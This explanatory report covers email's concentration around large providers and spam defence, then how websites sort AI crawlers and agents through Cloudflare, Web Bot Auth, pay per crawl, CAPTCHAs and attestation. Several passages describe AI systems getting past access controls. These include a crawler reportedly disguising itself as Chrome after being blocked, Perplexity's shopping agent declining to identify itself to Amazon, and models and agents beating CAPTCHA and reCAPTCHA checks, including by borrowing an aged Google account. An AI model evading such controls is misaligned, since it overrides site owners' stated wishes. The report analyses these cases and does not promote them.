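Nottingham names spam defence as one cause of email's concentration. Running a mail server has become "considerably more onerous", partly because the mechanisms for fighting unwanted mail are increasingly complex, so organisations have a reason to hand the job to someone with more expertise. Those who keep their own server have little recourse if a large provider decides their mail is unwanted.

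Nottingham cites Holzbauer and colleagues to support the link to concentration. They counted 481 documents about email in the series that includes the internet's technical standards, up from fewer than 100 two decades earlier. They also tested what senders' systems could do by asking volunteers to send one message to eleven addresses, each with a different technical setting, and checking which copies arrived. The 622 participants used 436 providers, and 80 per cent of these served fewer than 150 domains.

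Small operators often did better than large ones. For example, 58.5 per cent of the volunteers' providers checked the digital signatures that protect DNS answers from tampering, compared with 4 of 13 large providers. Holzbauer and colleagues suspect large companies hold back because strict checks can cause mail to go missing. They conclude that small operators add such features at a "disproportionate operational overhead".

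This shows that a small operator has a lot to keep up with, but not that the work made anyone give up, because the study did not measure how long the work took or why organisations changed provider. Many of the 481 documents have little to do with spam, and the tests left out SPF, DKIM and DMARC. The volunteers came largely from network operators' mailing lists and similar places, so they were probably keener and more skilled than most.

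The same experiment suggests that keeping spam out of a small server is easier than getting its outgoing mail accepted. Greylisting, which makes unfamiliar servers try again later, reduced spam by 36.9 per cent and stopped almost no legitimate mail. Refusing unencrypted connections reduced it by more than 65 per cent, although it would also have blocked about 10 per cent of the volunteers' providers. An operator can turn on either measure without anyone's permission, but the companies that receive outgoing mail decide whether to accept it.

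Operators who give up self-hosting tend to complain about outgoing mail. In *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years*, Fenollosa (2022) describes starting with a server at home in 1999, then moving to a rented one because many receivers refused mail from home connections. Fenollosa set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, joined Google's and Microsoft's programmes for senders, and got full marks from a testing service. The server's address had sent no spam in ten years, but messages still disappeared or went to spam folders. In September 2022 Fenollosa moved to one of the big providers.

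A careful operator may fail because neighbouring addresses have a poor reputation. *Email is getting harder to self-host. Or is it?* (2024), a post on the blog of APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, says that the authentication records are not hard to set up and that free software exists for every step. The trouble may come from other customers in the same range of addresses, and there is no clear way to appeal. In a comment, a New Zealand business owner describes losing money because a blocklist covered a range of 8,192 addresses that included the firm's own, which was clean.

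The APNIC post also reports the opposite view, that operators who cannot get past these obstacles lack the skills the modern internet requires. Fenollosa's account does not fit that view very well, but it is only one person's account, and nobody learned why the mail failed. People whose servers work also have less reason to write about them.

Some operators still host their own email. Even by the strict definition, 7,407 of the popular domains that Liu and colleagues studied were self-hosted in 2021. Sean Kamath also still hosts his own, despite the trouble with Google and Hotmail. Berezin told him that Hotmail's refusals almost always refer to Microsoft's internal list. Small senders can request removal through a form, and Microsoft does remove some, but sometimes it does not reply.

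Fenollosa proposed several changes:

- A ban should last ten minutes at first and get longer with each offence.
- Blocklists should not cover whole ranges of addresses.
- Receivers should send a daily notice about the mail they have deleted.
- Legitimate servers should be able to prove themselves, even for a fee.

The notices and appeals would help honest operators a great deal. Short first bans are harder to defend, because a spammer who rents a new address every few hours would never face a longer one.

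### Other reasons to move

Most people with personal accounts never ran a mail server. They moved from the mailbox their internet provider gave them to a free one on the web. When Gmail opened in 2004, it offered a gigabyte of storage, hundreds of times as much as its main rivals. Good spam filtering was also part of its appeal, but it came together with the storage and search, so it is hard to tell which of them attracted users.

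Organisations usually get email as part of a package of office software. According to *Heads in the Clouds* (2021), five companies ran email for 204 leading American research universities in 2020, or 78 per cent of the total. Google's product combines email with documents and the teaching tool Classroom, and Microsoft's combines it with Office and Teams. One university moved its staff and students to Microsoft to create a common platform, although its press release also mentioned security. Rao and colleagues describe a wider move in which firms, for economic reasons, stopped running their own email, file storage, backups and websites.

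An organisation that only wants to get rid of spam can hire a filtering company and keep its own mail server. All the domains that Rao and colleagues studied had hired a filtering company, but most also used an outside mailbox provider. Something other than incoming spam must have attracted them to those providers, perhaps the office software or the hope that mail from Google's or Microsoft's servers would be easier to deliver.

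Web hosting is a useful comparison because websites do not need email spam filters. Zembruzki, Sommese and colleagues (2021), in *Hosting Industry Centralization and Consolidation*, found that five American companies hosted more than a third of about 150 million domains, and that this share had risen slowly since 2017. In Rob's count of email in 2026, the five largest providers had 32.7 per cent. Email across ordinary domains is therefore about as concentrated as web hosting was five years earlier. But such counts can be misleading. Zembruzki and colleagues traced one big change in their ranking to 17 million placeholder sites that moved together from Cloudflare to Google's cloud.

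Among larger organisations, email seems more concentrated than web hosting. *Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors* (2026) measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. In a sample of British organisations, web servers scored 1,378, equivalent to about seven equal companies, and mail servers scored 2,797, equivalent to between three and four. Spam defence could explain the gap, but so could office suites, which usually include email but not a public website.

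The web is also an imperfect comparison, because defence against abuse may have helped to concentrate it too. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) found that Cloudflare accounted for 40.0 per cent of about 1.4 million website address records, and the top five companies for 63.5 per cent. Cloudflare's business includes protecting websites from attacks and unwanted bots.

Differences between countries are hard to explain by spam alone, since spammers can write to any country. In *From Diversity to Dominance*, Seijsener counted the email providers of nearly all domains under five European country endings. In 2025 the top five providers served 70.1 per cent of the domains in Estonia, 66.0 per cent in France, 61.0 per cent in Sweden, 42.3 per cent in Switzerland and 29.1 per cent in Slovakia. The leading provider in each country was local. Liu and colleagues found that Yandex and the Chinese company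 Tencent mostly serve domains from their own countries, while Google and Microsoft received the mail of 65 per cent of the Brazilian domains in their sample.

The success of local companies suggests that a provider can filter spam well enough without being as big as Google. But in the three countries with data from 2020, Microsoft's number of domains almost doubled by 2025. Seijsener found that Google grew more slowly there. In the sample that Liu and colleagues followed, Microsoft grew by 37 per cent in relative terms and Google by 9 per cent. If domain owners chose mainly on spam filtering, Google should have done better, since it has some of the best data on senders. Microsoft's strength is that many organisations already use its office software.

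### How much spam defence explains

In the sample, the top five companies gained 8.9 percentage points between 2017 and 2021. Google and Microsoft gained roughly 5.2 of these points, and Yandex, Proofpoint and Mimecast gained the other 3.7.

Proofpoint and Mimecast sell protection against spam, phishing and malicious attachments, so defence clearly drove their growth. Defence has also produced a concentrated filtering market. In the domains that Rao and colleagues studied, Proofpoint, Barracuda, Mimecast and Cisco had 89 per cent of filtering companies' customers.

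Spam defence is also a likely cause of the 3.8-point fall in self-hosting. The operators' accounts and the growing number of standards support this, although nobody has surveyed a representative group of former self-hosters about their reasons. More than a quarter of the domains that gave up self-hosting went to Google or Microsoft, and the rest went to many other providers or stopped running a mail server that the scans could reach. Former self-hosters therefore account for well under half of the two companies' gain.

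Most of the gain came from domains that already paid somebody else to handle their mail, so their owners did not move to avoid running a server. Some probably wanted better filtering or more reliable delivery, and others wanted shared calendars and documents. Spam defence probably explains much of the decline of self-hosting, but only a small part of Google's and Microsoft's lead over other providers.

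Even so, the decline of self-hosting matters more than you would expect from a change of a few percentage points, because independent operators can choose their own blocklists and rules for refusing mail, while customers of a large provider can adjust some settings but the provider decides how the filter works.

### Better inboxes, fewer ways to object

Gamba and colleagues examine this loss of control by comparing spam filters with ad blockers, the systems that choose what people see on social media, and automated financial advisers. They argue that the transition that greatly reduced the spam reaching people's inboxes also saw the collapse of the organised ability to challenge filtering rules. They call this general pattern depoliticization, in which a choice that people could argue about becomes a technical setting that is no longer open to argument.

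They identify three conditions that allow people to keep challenging such choices:

- **Public observability.** Outsiders must be able to do the job with information they can get without the platform's help. The volunteers who ran early blocklists could see spam arriving and publish its source. Modern filters rely on data about senders and users that only large providers have.
- **Independent infrastructure.** People must be able to put their knowledge to use on systems that the platform does not control. Anyone can still run a mail server with a public blocklist, but that has little effect on what Gmail or Outlook delivers.
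- **Governance that sustains contestation.** There must be a formal way to challenge decisions. Blocklist operators argued about their criteria in public, while large providers now settle them inside their own systems and in an industry group with restricted membership.

The first condition is the hardest to restore for email. Gamba and colleagues say their cases don't support the idea that a tool needs central control to work well, and they point out that the best ad blocker relies on lists that volunteers maintain in public. But anyone who opens a web page can see its advertisements, whereas to find out that an email sender has annoyed a thousand people, somebody has to collect their complaints.

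"Collapsed" also seems too strong for some parts of email. Spamhaus still publishes its lists and has a procedure for removal. The mailing list operators who objected to Yahoo's DMARC policy in 2014 helped shape the 2026 standard, although large providers are free to ignore it. The word fits the private filters at Gmail and Outlook much better, because most senders they block have nobody to appeal to.

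Gamba and colleagues acknowledge that their cases come only from the United States and the European Union, and that they ask whether users have power over these systems, not whether having it is good for them. They also note that users' interests can conflict. They say evidence against their theory would include a case in which people easily regained the ability to challenge decisions after losing it on several fronts, or one in which organised challenge lasted without the three conditions.

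The four histories also leave open whether inboxes could have improved without the loss of public control. They date both the move to machine-learning filters and the rise of the closed industry group to around 2006, and the same large companies were behind both. Separating the effects of the two would require a case in which providers pooled their data on senders and gave those senders a right of appeal, and none of the histories includes one.

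## Websites against AI crawlers and agents

Websites are about as open to strangers as mail servers. Anyone can write a program that requests pages, and a site has no reliable way to tell who is behind it. For years the best-known automated visitors, or bots, were the crawlers that copy pages for search engines. Many bots now collect text to train AI models, or visit a site to answer a question or complete a task for one person. Some website owners hire a company to sort these visitors, much as organisations hired filtering companies for their mail. The most prominent is Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of more than 20 per cent of the web, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by its employees Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear.

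### Crawlers that ignore the rules

A site can publish its wishes in robots.txt, a text file that crawlers should read before anything else. These two lines ask one crawler to stay away from the whole site:

`User-agent: TrainingBot1`

`Disallow: /`

This is only a request, and it works only if the crawler looks for its own name and complies. The name is also unreliable. A program identifies itself in the user-agent string it sends with each page request, and it can put any name there, as a forger can in the From line of an email.

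In 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, of getting around websites' blocks. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*, reports that after sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, Cloudflare found the company using the user-agent string of an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. Perplexity denied that it was training AI models.

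Even crawlers that follow a site's rules can overload a small site. Suppose a local history society has 50,000 pages of old records, which its server builds from a database on request. If 200 people a day look at five pages each, they make 1,000 requests. If ten companies' crawlers each copy the whole site once a week, they make about 71,000 requests a day. Storing ready-made copies of popular pages reduces the work of serving human visitors, but crawlers also request records that nobody has opened for months. The society pays for the extra capacity while the crawlers' owners get the benefit, which is a negative externality like the one spam creates.

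### How much traffic comes from bots

On 3 June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bot traffic had overtaken human traffic on the web, which he had not expected until the end of 2027. IBM's *The web's top user?* gives Cloudflare's figure for bots as 57.6 per cent of requests. The marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) points out that this covers only requests for HTML, the text and structure of a web page, on Cloudflare's own network. Counting only HTML probably raises the bots' share, since a person's browser also loads pictures that many crawlers skip. The security company Imperva counted all web traffic, including requests from apps, and put the bots' share at 51 per cent in 2024 and 53 per cent in 2025.

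Both companies sell protection against bots. Their figures also count long-established bots, such as search crawlers and tools that check whether a site is working, so they do not show that AI accounts for most web traffic.

Weiss and colleagues report that 52 per cent of crawler requests on Cloudflare's network in June 2026 were for AI training, up from 22 per cent in spring 2025. Another 36 per cent came from mixed-use crawlers, which collect pages for search, AI agents and training. That leaves at most 12 per cent for all other crawling, including crawling only for search engines.

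Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms is growing fastest. It grew by 7,851 per cent in a year, or about eightyfold, according to the security company HUMAN Security (Fortune, 2026). It started from a low base, and training crawlers still made up 67.5 per cent of AI-driven traffic.

### How Cloudflare sorts visitors

To use Cloudflare, a site's owner edits the domain's DNS records so that requests reach Cloudflare's machines first, much as the University of California, San Diego, pointed its MX record at Proofpoint. Cloudflare can then refuse a request, test the visitor, or pass the request on to the site.

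Cloudflare's main tool is a bot score between 1 and 99 for each request, where a low score means the visitor is probably a program. The score draws on factors such as the visitor's address, how its software sets up the connection, and patterns across Cloudflare's whole network. Suppose a bot asks 10,000 sites for three pages each. Three requests would not stand out to any single site's operator, but if a fifth of the sites use Cloudflare, the company sees 6,000 requests. A large mailbox provider has the same advantage when it judges a newsletter.

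Bot operators learn to get around fixed rules, for example by sending requests through cheap intermediary addresses. Cloudflare's *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that learns from live traffic and issues disposable rules. It aims to make automated attacks too expensive to sustain. Spam filters work the same way when they raise the number of sales a spammer needs to break even.

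A score that separates programs from people is not enough for a site owner who wants to admit some programs and block others. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI training crawlers by default on domains new to its network, although owners could allow them. It also offered to manage robots.txt files for site owners and to let them block AI bots on pages that carry advertising (Cloudflare, 2025). A year later, it gave all customers separate controls for Search, Agent and Training bots (Cloudflare, *Your site, your rules*, 2026).

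These controls depend on a directory of verified bots, whose operators Cloudflare has identified. Rijo writes that, to join, operators must identify their bots accurately and securely, do only what they say they will do, and avoid abusive behaviour. Cloudflare used to let all verified bots through automatically, but since July 2026 a bot's category has determined whether it gets in, as The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* explains.

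The directory, called BotBase, also shows how each bot uses content, for example whether it links to a page or reproduces it in full. Operators apply to join, and since August 2026 they have been able to edit an application and track its progress (Cloudflare, *BotBase for Operators*, 2026), which is more than Gmail offers most senders.

### Checking bots after approval

A verified bot can start misbehaving after it joins the list. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (16 October 2026) describes a system that keeps checking whether these bots obey sites' robots.txt rules and slow down when a site replies with code 429 ("Too Many Requests").

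Cloudflare distinguishes the risk of a single request from the trust a bot builds up over time. A polite-looking request may get a good bot score even if the same bot has ignored robots.txt on hundreds of sites over the past month. The new system uses the longer record to place the bot in a trust band, which shows how consistently it respects sites' preferences.

According to Rijo, the system is already running inside Cloudflare, but customers cannot use it yet. The company plans to publish the bands on Radar, its public statistics site, and later to let customers set a threshold below which they treat a bot's traffic differently. It has not set a date.

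In 2025 Cloudflare could only remove Perplexity's bot from its list of verified bots or leave it there. A graded record should let Cloudflare catch misbehaviour sooner and penalise small lapses less severely. But the record covers only verified bots, so it misses crawlers that pretend to be Chrome. Cloudflare has to find those by other means, such as the detection rules it added when it de-listed Perplexity.

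### Web Bot Auth

A list of approved bots is useful only if websites can tell those bots from impostors. At a meeting in July 2025, Mark Nottingham, who had written about the centralization of email and was then working for Cloudflare, reviewed the existing ways to identify bots, according to IETF minutes (2025). Anyone can copy a user-agent string. Checking the visitor's IP address works only if the bot's operator publishes a list of its addresses, and looking up the address's name in the DNS causes practical problems.

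Many bots also run on rented machines, so the address belongs to a cloud company. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, add that dedicated addresses are expensive and may come with a bad reputation from an earlier owner, which operators of small mail servers know well. Their draft standard, known as Web Bot Auth, works as follows:

1. The bot's operator publishes a public key, as for DKIM, but in a file on its own website instead of the DNS.
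2. The bot signs each request with the matching private key. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting, the web address where its public key can be found, and the times when the signature starts and stops being valid.
3. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can store the key for later visits.
4. The site decides whether to admit the bot, using whatever rules it likes.

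A signed request carries three extra lines, shown here in shortened form:

`Signature-Agent: sig="https://crawler.example"`

`Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" ...); created=...; expires=...; keyid="..."`

`Signature: sig=...`

The first line gives the location of the key. The second lists what the signature covers, including the name of the site (`@authority`). The third is the signature itself.

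DKIM also protects the body of a message, but a signature on a bot's request need not cover even the page the bot requests. Someone who copies a signed request could therefore reuse the signature on the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. Operators can limit a signature to one page for more protection.

Meunier and Major also require sites to store each key with the web address it came from and to look up the two together. Otherwise a scraper could sign with its own key, name a search engine's address in the first line, and get the search engine blamed. If someone steals a private key, its owner can only remove the matching public key from the file and wait for sites to refresh their stored copies.

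A valid signature shows that the sender holds a key published at a certain address, but not who runs the bot, whether it is harmless or whether it has permission to visit. An operator with a bad record can switch to a new address, as a spammer can switch domains. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

Someone who writes a bot at home can sign its requests with only a website and some free software, but the signature provides little information to a site that doesn't recognise the address.

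### Paying to crawl

A site that can identify a crawler can also charge it. Cloudflare introduced a service for this, pay per crawl, in July 2025. The site refuses a crawler's request with code 402, "Payment Required", and states a price. The crawler can repeat the request and agree to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the owner. Signatures prevent one company's crawler from running up a bill in another's name.

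If the history society charged a tenth of a cent per page and all ten crawlers paid, it would earn about $71 a day. But AI companies have little reason to pay for a small site's pages if they can find similar material elsewhere. Weiss and colleagues say that publishers and AI companies have signed more than 50 licensing agreements since 2023, and that large publishers have obtained meaningful deals. But they acknowledge that these deals are mostly negotiated one by one and are unlikely to replace all the income that publishers lose when AI systems answer readers' questions directly. Charging probably helps a small site mainly by keeping away crawlers that won't pay.

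### The crawler that sites cannot block

Google accounts for about 88 per cent of websites' referral visits, according to Weiss and colleagues, so an average site would lose most of these visits if it disappeared from Google's search results. Most leading AI companies use separate crawlers for search and for training, so a site can admit one and refuse the other. Google uses one crawler for both, which makes it hard for a site to take part in Google's search without also taking part in its AI products. Weiss and colleagues estimate that this gives Google access to about twice as much information as the leading AI companies have.

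Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this complaint, because it sells the controls that Google's design weakens. But regulators also consider Google unusually powerful. In October 2025 the British competition authority gave Google "Strategic Market Status", which, as Cloudflare explained, lets the authority set detailed rules for Google's conduct. Such rules could in principle require separate crawlers.

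In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that a mixed-use crawler would have to satisfy the rules for all its purposes. According to ITdaily's *Cloudflare introduces new rules for managing AI bots*, a site that blocked Training would also block the crawlers of Google, Microsoft's Bing and Apple, even when they were crawling for search. Site owners could switch this off before the 15 September deadline.

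On that day Cloudflare announced a softer arrangement, described in its *Have it both ways* (2026). Its "Accountable" designation, a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft, lets sites stay in search results while disallowing AI training. Crawlers that do not make their purposes clear get stricter treatment, judging by the title of PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*.

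Cloudflare can also copy a site's choices into its robots.txt file. The sample file in Cloudflare's *Say it once* includes a crawler called MixedUseBot-Extended. The name follows the pattern of Google-Extended, which sites put in robots.txt to refuse AI training without blocking Google's search crawler. For the largest mixed-use crawlers, sites therefore seem to be relying on a request again, although Cloudflare can notice and punish disobedience better than a single site can.

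The three companies reached this arrangement after Cloudflare threatened to block their crawlers on many sites at once. The history society could not have made that threat, so a powerful intermediary can help small sites too.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Agents are harder to sort than crawlers because they can use a customer's own computer and account. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can find and buy things on Amazon for its user. According to a court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next.

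Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against unauthorised access to computers, and under a similar Californian law.

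On 9 March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred Perplexity's assistant from the store. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if Amazon's customers had given theirs.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to consider AI agents under this law, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the user accesses them with the help of Perplexity's tool. This was close to the position of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a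 free-speech organisation that had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law (*Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*).

The court also thought the order would burden Perplexity unnecessarily and hold back a new technology. But Retail Insight Network notes that the judges limited their ruling to the facts of the case and set no broader principles for AI agents. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. A court could still rule differently on an agent that runs entirely on its maker's servers.

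The ruling did not order Amazon to serve the assistant, and Amazon can still try to detect it. If sites cannot use computer-fraud law to keep such agents out, they have more reason to buy technical protection, probably from companies that see a lot of traffic.

Perplexity's refusal to label its assistant also shows a weakness in schemes like Web Bot Auth. Email senders sign their mail because large providers treat unsigned mail worse. An agent's maker will want to sign requests only if sites welcome at least some signed agents or treat unsigned requests worse. If a shop uses the signature to block every agent, an agent that signs does worse than one that passes for a human customer.

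### Email and the web compared

The web's new defences resemble the ones for email, but they also differ in important ways:

| Email | Web | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| DKIM signature | Web Bot Auth signature | DKIM protects the text of a message, while a bot's signature may cover little more than the name of the site |
| Filter's verdict on one message | Bot score for one request | The filter can read the whole message, while the bot score usually has to judge a visitor from a brief request |
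| Gmail's reputation score for a domain | Cloudflare's trust band for a verified bot | Gmail relies partly on complaints from recipients, while Cloudflare measures whether a bot obeys sites' rules and plans to publish the result |
| Allowlist of trusted senders | Directory of verified bots | Senders on an allowlist normally get through, while a verified bot still depends on the site's settings for its category |
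| DMARC policy | robots.txt | The sender's domain publishes a DMARC policy, while the site that receives visitors publishes robots.txt |

The most important difference from email filtering is that a website's owner chooses the filter and can change it. Gmail users have little control over Google's filter and have to give up their gmail.com address if they leave. A site's owner can admit search crawlers while refusing training crawlers, and can leave Cloudflare by editing DNS records, without changing the site's address. Weiss and colleagues say that Cloudflare shows publishers which AI companies tried to reach their pages and how often, whereas email users rarely learn which messages a server refused on their behalf.

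This makes Cloudflare less of a gatekeeper than Gmail, as long as site owners use their choices. Many owners probably never change the initial settings, so Cloudflare's default for new domains works much like a rule. Cloudflare also decides each bot's category. If it wrongly classed a small search engine as a training crawler, every site that blocks the Training category would block the search engine at once, much as one entry on a popular blocklist could stop a sender's mail wherever the list was used.

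As with email, the party the filter blocks is not a customer. Gmail users have some reason to want fewer false positives, but a website owner often loses nothing by blocking a small crawler, even if other people would have benefited from its visit.

### Who might be left outside

Small search engines are an example. Google can send a site thousands of visitors, but a new search engine has to copy a large part of the web before it can send any. A site owner who blocks it will not notice any loss. If many owners block it, the search engine cannot become good enough to be worth admitting. New mail servers face the same problem when they try to build a reputation.

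Archives have even less to offer websites, since they copy whole pages and send few visitors back. Systems that learn from common patterns can also mistake people with unusual browsers for bots. Web Bot Auth does not help these people because it identifies bots, not people. With other methods, visitors prove that they are human or that their device is genuine.

Critics raised several such cases when the IETF's Web Bot Auth group met in Montreal in November 2025. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), Daniel Gillmor imagined a bot from Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, checking what prices a shop shows to anonymous visitors. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could block it. Gillmor also feared that crawler operators and site owners would keep trying to outwit each other regardless, so that the standard would mainly provide "a fast lane for well-resourced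 providers". Alissa Cooper expected commercial companies to be fine and wanted the group to focus on independent good actors with fewer resources.

These were predictions, and the critics did not name any organisations that the standard had already shut out. But the Consumer Reports example is hard to answer, because the bot can only do its work if the shop does not recognise it. A shop that wants to mislead investigators can refuse a bot in the same way as a site that wants to protect itself from overload.

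Others doubted that identity was the right thing to check. Eric Rescorla wanted to protect sites from heavy traffic without harming anonymous browsing, and did not see why sites had to tell one bot from another. Cooper thought identity was a poor substitute for looking at what a bot does. Cloudflare's October 2026 system partly meets Cooper's objection because it measures behaviour, but it can measure only bots that have first identified themselves.

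John Levine, co-editor of the DMARC standard, found the discussion very similar to the one about spam. He told the group that email reputation was still imperfect after three decades and advised it to study the bad ideas from that history as well as the good ones.

### Cloudflare's answers and the state of the standard

Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare told the Montreal meeting that the aim was also to get bots fair access to the internet. Weiss and colleagues reject the charge that Cloudflare wants to wall off the web. They argue that site owners needed control because robots.txt was voluntary, and that an AI company has little reason to negotiate with a publisher whose pages it can take anyway. This is a convincing defence of blocking, but a site can block crawlers without a very large intermediary.

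Cloudflare's size makes its lists and scores matter more. Besides its share of the whole web, it serves 36 per cent of the most-visited websites. Nearly 80 per cent of leading AI companies are also customers, so it sells services to many of the companies whose bots it judges. This could make it more even-handed, because it has reasons to keep both websites and AI companies happy, or more lenient towards its biggest customers. Publishing its trust bands would help outsiders judge whether it favours those customers.

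Nottingham also warned the Montreal meeting that reputations would build up over time, creating a risk of centralization among bots. If that happened, the large crawlers that sites already know would gain the most, even if many companies competed to sell filters.

The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* charter leaves this problem unsolved, because it excludes assigning reputations to bots and defining a vocabulary for their purposes. It calls for a document on the effects on the openness of the web, and warns against "architectural bottlenecks". The standard will let a bot prove its identity, but site owners and companies such as Cloudflare will still decide how much to trust it. Email works similarly, with public standards for signatures and private reputation scores.

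Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose an alternative in which a site could tell wanted from unwanted traffic and limit how much a bot requests, without tying each request to a particular sender. This would make it harder for a shop to single out the Consumer Reports bot, and harder to build a long public record of which crawlers ignore robots.txt.

The agenda for the group's July 2026 meeting set aside 40 minutes for each of the two proposals (IETF, 2026). By 1 September the group had adopted the signature proposal, which Meunier wrote with Sandor Major of Google, as a working draft. It had planned to submit a finished standard for approval in April. Cloudflare has accepted signed requests from verified bots since July 2025, so operators already have a reason to use signatures. The anonymous alternative has no comparable backer.

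## Proving that a visitor is human or a device is approved

Bots can now identify themselves by signing their requests, but a bot posing as a person will leave the signature out. Websites therefore also look for evidence of a human visitor that a program cannot supply. For about twenty years most used puzzles. Many now check the visitor's browser, account or device instead, and several groups are working on credentials that show the holder is a real person.

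### Why the puzzles stopped working

CAPTCHAs are puzzles, such as typing distorted letters or picking out the traffic lights in a grid of photographs. A site might show one before it lets a visitor open an account or post a comment, because a program could otherwise do these things thousands of times.

Spammers were already getting people to solve CAPTCHAs for them in the 2000s, and software has since caught up with people on many kinds of puzzle. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a test of 20 modern kinds, people succeeded 93.3 per cent of the time and every AI model did far worse. Nine months later, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) reported that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved some existing puzzles every time. On a harder puzzle that involves comparing pictures with a set of rules, models succeeded 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

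Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, had eight AI models operate a web page the way a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and dragging. The table gives the success rates of the three best models.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of puzzle on a clean page | 90.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| The same kinds on a cluttered page | 79.2% | 65.8% | 70.4% |
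| Harder versions of five kinds | 62.0% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
| Eight kinds, with the solving process also checked | 23.8% | 45.0% | 26.3% |

In the last test, the model also had to reach the answer in a plausible way, for example by dragging a slider continuously. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 88 per cent of the same eight kinds of puzzle when only the answer counted. A site can therefore learn a lot from how a visitor solves a puzzle, but stronger models have come out since. People who use a keyboard or a screen reader also move through a page in unusual ways, so stricter checks on movement would probably reject more of them.

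Attackers do not need a leading AI model. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven services that sell CAPTCHA solutions for between $0.10 and $5.00 per thousand. Each service passed Google's picture test, reCAPTCHA v2, in all 100 attempts. Getting past the puzzles to open 10,000 fake accounts would therefore cost at most $50. Attackers may not need to buy solutions at all, since a system built on free models passed 92.6 per cent of 500 real reCAPTCHA sessions in *Robot Visions* (2026).

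### Scores that favour familiar visitors

Many sites no longer show most visitors a puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 works in the background and gives each visit a score between 0 and 1, based on signals such as the visitor's browser and behaviour. By default, a score above 0.5 counts as human. This leaves CAPTCHA-solving services with no puzzle to solve, and the seven tested got past the check only 23 per cent of the time on average.

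Ousat and colleagues then tested what the score depends on by giving the same AI agent different browsers and Google accounts. In 20 attempts with each setup, it failed every time with its own automated browser, with ordinary Chrome in a private window, and with Chrome and a new Google account. With a Google account that had a long history of ordinary use, it got through at least 18 times out of 20. A second agent had the same results.

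So the score seems to depend more on whether Google already knows the account than on whether the visitor acts like a person. Sender reputation has a similar effect in email. A bot operator can obtain an established account and reuse it, while a person who avoids Google's services may look like a newcomer on every visit. The experiment tested only agents, so it does not show how often such a person fails.

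The market for bot checks is far more concentrated than email. Ousat and colleagues also looked for four leading checks on the home pages of about 350,000 popular sites, and the two versions of reCAPTCHA made up 92 per cent of those they found. Cloudflare's Turnstile made up 5 per cent and hCaptcha, an independent rival, 3 per cent.

Zhen (2026), in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, gives a familiar reason for using a large provider. Zhen says that Google protects more than 14 million domains and that this gives its customers protection "that local data alone can not match". Zhen manages the product and has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because Cloudflare's bot scores benefit from scale in the same way.

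### How device attestation works

An attestation is a signed statement by a trusted party that something is genuine. Device attestation lets a phone or computer prove to a website that its manufacturer recognises it. A typical system works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a protected chip inside each device. The owner cannot copy the key.
2. When a site asks for proof, the device uses the key to sign a statement about itself, for example that it is running the manufacturer's unmodified software.
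3. The manufacturer, acting as the "attester", checks the statement.
4. If the statement is correct, an issuer signs a token, a short piece of data that works like a ticket.
5. The device hands the token to the site, which checks the issuer's signature.

With ordinary signatures, the issuer could keep a copy of every token and compare records with the site to find out which device had visited. Privacy Pass, a set of standards that the IETF published in 2024, prevents this. One version uses a blind signature, which lets the issuer sign a token without seeing it.

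In a toy example, the issuer's public key is the pair of numbers 3 and 33, and its private key is 7. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33.

- The device wants a signature on the token 5. It picks a random number, 2, and disguises the token by computing 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7.
- The issuer signs by raising this 7 to the power of its private key. 7⁷ leaves a remainder of 28.
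- The device removes the disguise by dividing 28 by its random number, which gives 14. This is a valid signature on 5.
- The site checks it with the public key. 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, the original token.

The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the site sees only 5 and 14. They cannot match the two pairs, because only the device has the random number. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the private key.

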